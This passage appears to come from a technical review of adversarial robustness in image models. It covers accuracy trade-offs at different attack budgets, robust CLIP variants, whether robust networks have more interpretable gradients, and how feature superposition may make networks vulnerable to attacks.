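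The attack had changed what some of the images showed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if one person recognised the labelled class with high confidence, or if at least two of four labellers, one of them GPT-4, chose it. By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

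The study was small, and its 90% does not measure how well people withstand attacks, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would fool a person most. People also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their unaltered form, so about three or four of the missing ten points probably come from pictures that are hard to recognise anyway. The human estimate and the fitted limit may be so close partly by coincidence.

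Still, the invalid images weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are well separated, because they measured existing photographs and an attacker can create other images. A change of 8/255 can sometimes produce a picture that people would put in another class. A network that also puts it in that class is then marked wrong, because it is scored against the original label. This limits robust accuracy, but it can reduce clean accuracy only if similar pictures also appear among ordinary photographs with the other label.

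Even a network that matched people's robust accuracy might classify images by different rules than people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images that one robust ImageNet network assigned to one class and a second network assigned to another, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On these images, 17 other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

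### The cost at different attack strengths

Results at a single budget, such as 8/255, don't show how the accuracy loss grows as the budget increases. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network at five budgets and tested each version at all five. The results below are for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Their attack was weaker than AutoAttack, so the figures are comparable with one another but not with the leaderboard.

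| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.37% | 50.41% | 5.44% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 88.55% | 78.66% | 50.20% | 14.12% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 88.50% | 81.91% | 63.93% | 28.29% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 86.72% | 81.90% | 68.66% | 39.79% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 82.57% | 78.13% | 68.15% | 45.09% |
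| One network, told the budget | 94.56% | 88.49% | 82.32% | 68.87% | 46.63% |

The first step adds by far the most robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises accuracy against an attack of that size by 38 points. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.5 points and raises accuracy against the strongest attack by only 5.3. On Tiny ImageNet, training a smaller network at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and raised accuracy against attacks of that size by 18 points. A developer who only needs protection from very small changes can therefore get it with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

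The last row is Hou and Liu's own method. They give the network the attack budget as an additional input, which rescales its internal activations, and train it on a mixture of budgets. The resulting network does about as well at each budget as five specialised ones, with 4.6% more parameters than a single network. The method was less successful on Tiny ImageNet, where the wide version scored 21.82% against attacks of 8/255, while a specialised network scored 39.61%.

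The method makes it easy to trade clean accuracy for robustness after training, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The figures of 94.56% and 46.63% come from different settings of the network. The operator must choose a setting before knowing whether an image has been altered, and an attacker who can guess the setting can exploit that choice.

Combining two networks comes closer to a real improvement, because it needs no information about the attack. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. It reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A robust WideResNet-70-16 alone, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, reached 93.25% and 70.69%. The combination was therefore nearly two points more accurate on clean images and about one point less accurate under attack. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than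 that of the ordinary network on the leaderboard, though that network is much less accurate than the best ordinary ones, which reach 99.5%.

### Pre-training and transfer to new tasks

Adversarial training sometimes raises clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in a digit experiment with few training images, and *RobustART* (2021) found it on full-sized ImageNet with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.5/255. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose for transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks without convolution or attention) but fell for convolutional networks. With such a small budget, the altered images may mainly add variety to the training data.

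Pre-training a network on another dataset can also make it more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, a 2019 entry on RobustBench, has almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as Mądry and colleagues' network (87.11% against 87.14%) but higher robust accuracy (54.92% against 44.04%). The two networks differ slightly in depth, so pre-training may not explain the whole improvement.

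Adapting a pre-trained network may require changing only a small part of it. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained ImageNet-pre-trained ViT-B networks on CIFAR-10, updating only the weights that responded most strongly to attacks. A network with 3.6% of its weights trainable withstood each of the four attacks they tried better than one with every weight trainable. The method saves memory but not computation, because it still calculates how every weight should change.

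The largest experiments use CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples of the task, by comparing each image with a short description of each class and picking the best match. Two methods, FARE and TeCoA, make an existing CLIP robust by briefly training it on attacked ImageNet images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on about a billion captioned images from the web, and called the resulting model ΔCLIP.

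The table compares these models on ImageNet and three test sets with unusual images. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that an older network misclassified, ObjectNet shows everyday objects in odd positions and settings, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Only the second column involves an attack, with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
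|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 75.5% | – | 70.8% | 68.9% | 59.6% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 58.4% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 54.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 68.3% |

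A version of standard CLIP for larger images had 76.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0% under attack. ΔCLIP, which takes images of the same size, was 1.8 points less accurate on clean images and 60 points more accurate under attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe this as robustness with little or no loss of accuracy.

That conclusion is too strong, because ΔCLIP had other advantages. It is larger and was trained on more than twice as many images, and half of its captions were synthetic, written to describe the images better. An ordinary CLIP with the same size and data might be considerably more accurate than 76.6%. Adversarial training also often takes five to ten times as much computation, which could have gone into training a better ordinary model. The comparison does show that a robust model can now be about as accurate as a widely used ordinary one, which was not true of the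 first robust ImageNet networks.

Brief adversarial training can reduce accuracy on other datasets even when ImageNet accuracy improves. TeCoA at 2/255 scored 4.6 points higher than standard CLIP on ImageNet, which it had just been trained on, but 38 points lower on ImageNet-A. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied where this loss arises by copying layers one after another from FARE into standard CLIP. The first few layers supplied most of the robustness. Copying the later layers reduced both clean and robust accuracy on flower photographs, which FARE's training had not covered.

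They then left CLIP's original weights unchanged, blurred the input slightly and added a fixed adjustment to the first block of layers. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, this beat FARE by 10.8% on clean images and 4.4% under attack, using about 2,000 training images instead of 1.28 million. Much of the accuracy FARE lost on new tasks was therefore due to its training method and wasn't necessary for robustness.

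### Ordinary changes in data

Without adversarial training, more accurate models are usually also more robust to ordinary changes, as Taori and colleagues found in tests on newly collected photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger models were more robust too. The success rate of attacks, which included blur, noise and other common corruptions, fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Among four sizes of DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, corruptions succeeded 28.3% of the time against the smallest and 9.6% against the largest, although all four had learned from the same images. The paper's scaling fit is more recent than Bartoldson and colleagues', but it doesn't test the limit they predicted because it combines many kinds of change and mostly concerns ordinary models.

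The effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on how the test images differ from ordinary ones. Mouton and colleagues' robust networks did better on most corrupted medical images, and in the CLIP table, accuracy on drawings hardly fell at the lower training budget. Drawings keep an object's outline but lose its texture, so relying less on fine detail does little harm there. But robust versions of CLIP did much worse than the original on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which show real objects in difficult scenes.

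The attacks used in training account for at least part of those losses, because both FARE and TeCoA lost more with a training budget of 4/255 than with 2/255 on the same images. The rest could come from retraining CLIP on ImageNet, which might lower accuracy even without attacks. The cause is less clear for ΔCLIP, which scored 31 points lower on ImageNet-A than the standard CLIP model for large images. Another ordinary CLIP model with different training data scored 46.5%, also 31 points lower.

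*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP made robust through adversarial training with FARE or TeCoA. The robust versions were comparable to standard CLIP on ImageNet but worse on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.17%. They also did worse on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog", where they averaged 31.6%. SigLIP2, a newer model without adversarial training, did best in nearly all the tests. Better general training helped more with these images than adversarial training did.

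A sticker with a misleading word on it falls outside the usual threat model because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Adversarial training protects against small changes to every pixel and may leave a model more dependent on large, clear shapes, including letters. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked a robust model that answers questions about images, the attack sometimes produced readable text in the picture, which fits this explanation.

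Robots face ordinary changes all the time, and a brief error can matter more than average performance. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a small robot that followed a person from about a metre away and started or stopped in response to gestures. The robot behaved best in real use after ordinary training, even though an attacker could then make it crash. Robust training provably ruled out such crashes but made the robot perform significantly worse, and stricter guarantees made it worse still.

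Making a model robust therefore reduces accuracy mainly when the goal is to resist a worst-case attacker, and the loss grows steeply with the size of the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Among ordinary models, at least, the more accurate ones also tend to be more robust to new photographs and common corruptions. Adversarial training is not a reliable way to get this second kind of robustness, since it can make the same model better on blurred images and worse on unusual scenes. More data, longer training and gentler ways of adapting a model have all reduced the accuracy lost by resisting an attacker, so part of the loss comes from limited resources and current methods. It is still unknown how much would remain without those limits, because no benchmark compares the best possible robust model with the best possible ordinary one.

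## Are adversarially robust image models easier to interpret?

Adversarial training makes an image model's input gradients look more like the objects in the picture, and makes pictures easier to reconstruct from the model's internal activations. It is less clear whether either effect helps people understand the model, because most of the evidence concerns how an explanation looks rather than how well it describes what the model computes.

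### Gradients and reconstructed images

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like static, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values. The researchers judged the pictures only by eye and call these experiments exploratory.

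They also followed the gradient much further than an attacker normally would. On CIFAR-10, they trained the robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314, then let the attack move each image by up to 4.7. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for an ordinary network, but often looked like pictures of another class for the robust one.

Adversarial training isn't the only robustness method that can produce perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients that match features people recognize. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input.

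Other evidence comes from inverting a network, which means finding an image that matches a given set of internal activations. Ilyas and colleagues did this when they built their robust training set. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the activations of robust networks are approximately invertible. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to turn activations back into images, and got better reconstructions from a robust network than from standard ones.

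Reconstruction quality measures how much visible information the activations keep, but it doesn't show which part of that information the network uses to choose a class. For example, the activations could preserve the colour of the sky even if it has no effect on whether the network classifies the picture as a bird.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Part of the effect on gradients follows from geometry. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start with a linear classifier that multiplies an image x by weights w and uses the sign of the total as its answer. The gradient of this score is w itself. To flip the answer, an attacker must bring the score w · x to zero, and the shortest change that does so points along w. Its length is

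distance = |w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a given image, the boundary is therefore furthest away when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

An image with two pixels, (3, 4), has length 5. A linear classifier with weights (4, 3) gives it a score of 24, its distance to the decision boundary is 4.8, and the cosine between the image and the classifier's gradient, which is its weight vector, is 0.96. With weights (4, −2), the score is 4, the distance is 0.89 and the cosine is 0.18. Both classifiers assign the image to the same class, but a much smaller change can fool the second, whose gradient looks less like the image.

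A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so it can't resemble all of them. In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image, but the network also adds constants, called biases, which weaken the link. Etmann and colleagues prove that

estimated distance ≤ alignment + |bias term| / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the gap in score between the top class and its nearest rival, and alignment is |x · g| / ‖g‖. The distance estimate assumes the network is linear near the image. If the bias term is small, a distant boundary implies a high alignment, but the inequality also allows a high alignment when the boundary is close.

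Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks they had made robust by penalising large gradients. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A gradient that resembles a photograph is therefore poor evidence that this particular photograph is hard to attack. The alignment score is also a crude measure of interpretability because it ignores the sign of the match, so a gradient resembling the photograph's negative would score as highly as one resembling the photograph.

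### Directions in which images vary

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) offer a different explanation, based on the image manifold, the small part of the space of all possible pixel values that contains realistic pictures. To estimate how far each attacked image was from the manifold, they trained a generative network to compress and rebuild images, then measured the distance between the attacked image and its rebuilt version. Attacks on adversarially trained networks left images closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still.

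They conjecture that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which the data vary little, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. The earlier task with two features of different size shows how this could happen. The most accurate linear classifier relies mainly on the small feature, which varies less, so its gradient is 79 degrees from the line joining the two class averages. The best robust classifier relies mainly on the large feature, and its gradient is 6 degrees from that line.

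Someone comparing typical members of the two classes would find the robust gradient far more natural. But the small feature was as informative as the large one, so relying less on the small feature reduced clean accuracy.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make the manifold account more precise. They split the gradient g into a part along the manifold and a part, g_off, at right angles to it. When the noise in an image is very small, the output changes by roughly the gradient times the noise. The share of the squared change that comes from off-manifold noise is therefore

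‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

If the part of the gradient along the manifold has length 3 and the part off it has length 4, off-manifold noise causes 16/25, or 64%, of the response. A network is robust to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

This is close to a restatement, and it doesn't explain why robust training shrinks the off-manifold part more. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so losing sensitivity off the manifold does less harm to classification. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

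Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they increased the strength of robust training, networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

They scored the gradients by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, which gives the direction in which an image would become more typical of its class. For the comparison, they used a standard measure of visual similarity that is itself based on a neural network. The match was best at an intermediate level of robustness and got worse beyond it, so a more robust network doesn't always have a more natural-looking gradient.

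Losing off-manifold sensitivity may do more harm than this account suggests. The experiments estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and may drop faint detail. After Prach and Lampert removed the main patterns from CIFAR-10 images, their ordinary network classified most of the images correctly from the faint patterns that remained. If the autoencoder drops patterns like these, some of the sensitivity counted as off-manifold helps with classification.

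### Removing the highlighted pixels

A sharp picture of which pixels matter to a network is weak evidence of how the network makes its decision. Kim and colleagues give the example of Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, two methods for drawing such pictures. Both produce clear images, but Weili Nie and co-authors showed in 2018 that they partly recover the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision.

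Kim and colleagues therefore tested gradients by removing pixels from CIFAR-10:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant value.
3. Train new networks on the altered images and measure how far accuracy falls, compared with removing pixels at random.

If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked pixels should cause a large fall, and removing the lowest-ranked pixels should cause a small one. The gradients scored better on both tests as the attack used in adversarial training got stronger, except for plain gradients from ℓ2-trained networks in the second test.

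In the same experiment, apart from that exception, the gradient scores fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose. This trade-off appeared with one small network design, which reached only 73.6% accuracy with ordinary training, and one way of improving gradients. It could come from the method rather than the task. The networks with the most natural-looking gradients in Srinivas and colleagues' experiments were still accurate, although that study used a different measure. Kim and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with better explanation methods, since multiplying each gradient value by its pixel value already improved the scores.

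Retraining also limits what the test can show. Suppose an ordinary network recognises ships partly by a faint pattern in the water, so a faithful map would highlight the water. If the researchers cover the water and train a new network, it can learn to use the hull instead, and accuracy will hardly fall. The map would score badly even though it correctly showed what the original network used. Robust networks might therefore score well because they use pixels that would be useful to any network, even if their gradients are no more faithful.

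### Training for better explanations

If robustness improves a network's gradients, improving the gradients might also make a network more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They adversarially trained one network, averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each training image, and removed small values to produce a map for each image. They then trained a new network, without adversarial examples, to classify the images while keeping its gradients small and similar to these maps.

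The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against a 40-step attack. The robust maps came from the adversarially trained network in the second row, which was trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 80/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 80/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
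| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Robust maps with pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Robust maps | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |

Much of the robustness comes from small gradients, since even shuffled maps raised accuracy under the 4/255 attack from 0.74% to 29.19%. Intact maps added another 17 points, so their content matters too. On handwritten digits, shuffling more pixels made the networks less robust even though their gradients became smaller.

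But the useful maps came from a network that was already robust, and they may have carried information about which features to use. Maps from an ordinary network worked no better than shuffled ones. Noack and colleagues argue that the new network did more than copy the robust one, because averaged maps worked better against the ℓ∞ attacks than the robust network's plain gradients, which look less clear. They don't recommend the method as a defence, and adversarial training performed better on both clean and attacked images.

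Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. They report that these classifiers were significantly robust across several datasets and architectures, and that closer alignment increased robustness. Adding their training objective to existing adversarial training methods made the resulting classifiers more robust.

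Another approach is to train networks so that their explanations stay the same under attack. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses maps that score how much each region of an image supports a class. Up to a scaling factor, the region scores add up to the class's total score. If "dog" has a total of 8 and "cat" has 3, an attacker who wants the answer "cat" must lower the dog total, raise the cat total, or both, by at least 5 combined. The two maps must then also change by at least 5 combined. If no allowed attack can change the maps that much, the network will keep its answer.

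They trained networks to minimise how much an attack changes the maps, and tested them on CIFAR-10 with a 200-step attack of size 8/255. Two versions of the method reached 27.0% and 29.0% robust accuracy, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. Their clean accuracy was 73.5% and 69.0%, compared with 72.0% for adversarial training.

The adversarial training in this comparison was weak, since Mądry and colleagues' larger network was still 45.8% accurate under attacks with the same budget. Each figure is also uncertain by several percentage points because the test used only 200 images. Boopathy and colleagues' method is related to adversarial training, since it searches for a damaging perturbation at every training step, but it targets the maps instead of the loss. It trains the maps to be stable, which doesn't necessarily make them easy to read.

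### Estimating robustness from gradients

If robust models usually have aligned gradients, it might be possible to identify them by their gradients, without running an attack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 38 image classifiers, vision-language models and models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers computed each model's gradient on ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places, then measured how well the edges in the gradient matched the edges in the photograph.

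Within groups of comparable models, this score ranked two models' robustness in the same order as a 50-step attack in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values reduced agreement to 62.1%, so most of the information was in the spatial pattern. Agreement was about 96% for classifiers under ℓ2 attacks but between 70% and 76% for the five question-answering models.

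The score is useful for quick screening, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is robust. A version of CLIP trained with TeCoA ranked first among seven vision-language models when they were tested with attacks, but usually fifth by the gradient score. The score was also less reliable for ranking some vision transformers, which had patchy gradients. Wang and colleagues present the score as a complement to attacks and describe the general theory behind it as an open problem.

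### Does a clearer gradient describe the model better?

The input gradient faithfully describes how any network responds to very small changes to an image, even when the gradient looks like static. Robust training therefore changes the network here rather than correcting a misleading explanation. The new network relies less on non-robust features, so its gradient looks more familiar.

For larger changes, robustness might make gradients more faithful, because a gradient describes a network over a wider range when the network is nearly linear. Etmann and colleagues found some evidence for this by multiplying each pixel by its gradient value and adding up the results. In a network without biases, this total equals the gap between the top two class scores. In their least robust ImageNet network, the median size of the total was about 40% of the median gap, compared with almost 100% in the most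 robust ones. On handwritten digits, however, it was close to 100% in most networks but below half in the most robust ones.

Evidence about what robust networks use is clearer when the relevant parts of an image are known in advance. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to images of digits, where it carried no information about the label. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The researchers tested the trained networks directly, so the result avoids the problem that retraining causes. It supports the view that robust networks concentrate on relevant parts of the image, at least in this simple case.

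A network can concentrate on the object and still classify it differently from a person. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, robust networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. A gradient that traces a bird can make a viewer wrongly confident that the network recognises birds as people do. Kim, Etmann, Srinivas and their respective colleagues scored gradients with automatic measures, and none of their studies had people use gradients to predict a network's answers or find its mistakes.

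Clear gradients from a robust network also don't show how an ordinary one works. A hospital that uses an ordinary network for its higher accuracy would learn little about that network by inspecting a robust version, because the two may rely on different patterns in the same scan.

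## Does storing many features in few dimensions make models both fragile and hard to interpret?

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. The overlaps make the network's internal activity hard to read, and an attacker may be able to exploit them. If both problems have this cause, reducing superposition should improve both robustness and interpretability. It might also reduce capability, because a network without overlaps has room for fewer features. Experiments support this account well in very small networks, but results from larger ones are mixed.

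### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with two neurons has a two-dimensional space, which fits only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of them.

Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's activations, h, are then the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can estimate how active feature j is by projecting h onto vⱼ:

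vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over all the other features i

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others.

Accepting some interference is worthwhile if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress feature values through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With two dimensions available, a network stored only the two most important of five features if all five were usually active, but stored more if they were rarely active. One arrangement stores two features in opposite directions on the same line. If their activations are a and b, the layer holds a − b. The network treats a positive value as a and the size of a negative value as b, which is correct unless both features are active at once.

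Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may work like noisy copies of much larger ones that have a separate neuron for every feature. Superposition would then help make a network of a given size capable.

Superposition would also make the network harder to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated features. Such neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that features at right angles to one another can also produce them. If two such features lie at 45 degrees to a layer's two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other.

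To recover the underlying features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a few active features from a large learned set. A common version minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where x′ is the reconstruction, zᵢ is the activation of the autoencoder's feature i, and λ controls how strongly training favours using few features. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the network itself uses these features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and co-authors in which autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

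Interference also complicates the connections between features. Two features in successive layers can appear connected only because one of them overlaps with a third feature that is actually connected to the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example.

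### How an attacker can use the overlaps

Suppose a layer stores a target feature and 100 others, each overlapping with the target by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. This is realistic, since 101 directions in 50 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.1. Each feature has its own input, and an attacker can change every input by up to 0.05.

Changing the target's input alone shifts its readout by 0.05. If the attacker instead raises the features with positive overlaps and lowers those with negative ones, the readout shifts by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, ten times as much.

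Ordinary inputs rarely do this. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, about two of the other 100 are active at a time. With activations of 0.5, those two shift the target's readout by at most 0.1, and their effects may cancel out. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.15 from the readout and setting any negative result to zero, but this also makes its readings of real activations slightly too low. The coordinated attack still leaves a false activation of 0.35.

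The attacker's advantage depends on how the budget is measured. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input has its own limit, so changing one input doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, an attacker who changes 100 inputs equally can change each by only 0.005. The shift is then 100 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.05, the same as from changing the target alone, and the best mixture of the two gives only 0.071. In general, if the directions are evenly spread, superposition multiplies the largest shift an ℓ2 attack can produce by the square root of the number of features per dimension.

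Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples in linear models also relied on many small effects adding up. Superposition could explain why so many unrelated inputs affect the same output. But in a real image network, each pixel affects many features, so an attacker may not be able to adjust the features independently.

### Experiments on very small networks

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 dimensions. They varied how often the features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Networks had more superposition when features were active less often, and the networks with more superposition generally made larger errors under an ℓ2 attack sized at 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs.

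Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs used to test the network, so this comparison doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis also varied robustness while keeping the kind of data the same. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

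Stevinson and colleagues studied classification with an artificial task where each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network has to pass the evidence for k classes through m dimensions. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one, which avoids the dispute over attacks that alter the true class.

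To make the network choose class t over class s, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. If Wₑ is the matrix that maps inputs into the narrow layer, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes, the most effective ℓ2 change is proportional to

Wₑᵀ (wₜ − wₛ)

In the trained networks, this means changing the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ, including classes unrelated to s or t. A standard search found attacks whose cosine similarity to this prediction was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 is a perfect match). For random directions, the similarity was about zero.

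The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The formula is the gradient of the score difference, which holds for any linear network. Since the search also follows gradients, it should find nearly the same attack as the formula whether or not the network's classes overlap.

Better evidence comes from changing how tightly the network packs the classes. The table gives robust accuracy under an attack of size 0.2.

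| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone can't explain these results. Robust accuracy was 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions, but 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions. When the network had one dimension per class, it stored the classes at right angles to each other, and in 1,000 attacks its answer changed only when the correct answer changed too.

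Superposition may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so the best attack stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

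### Which features does adversarial training remove?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. Elimadi tested this on networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The values of the 30 features labelled robust were multiplied by 6, and those of the 70 labelled non-robust by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

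This result probably follows from how Elimadi built the data. The non-robust features were 30 times weaker than the robust ones, so leaving one out adds only about 1/900 as much to a squared-error loss as leaving out a robust one. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input length, which works out at between 0.9 and 1.4 for these data. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could overwrite it several times over. Almost any method that took the attack into account would ignore these features, with or without superposition.

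Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the retained ones, but the calculation is unclear. The printed formula, WWᵀ, gives a 20 × 20 matrix that compares the dimensions, whereas comparing the 100 features requires the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. This may be a misprint that didn't affect the results. But Elimadi also apparently rescaled the directions before measuring interference, which would give weight to dropped features that the network had shrunk to almost nothing.

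An earlier experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of unequal strengths by making all 100 features equally strong. Adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than ordinary networks did at each of the four levels of sparsity. This supports the claim that adversarial training removes features, although Elimadi had chosen a range of sparsity where the effect was consistent. The experiment can't show that adversarial training removes non-robust features in particular, because the features were all alike.

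### Evidence from image networks

Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized image network, so researchers measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used four versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features on each version's activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

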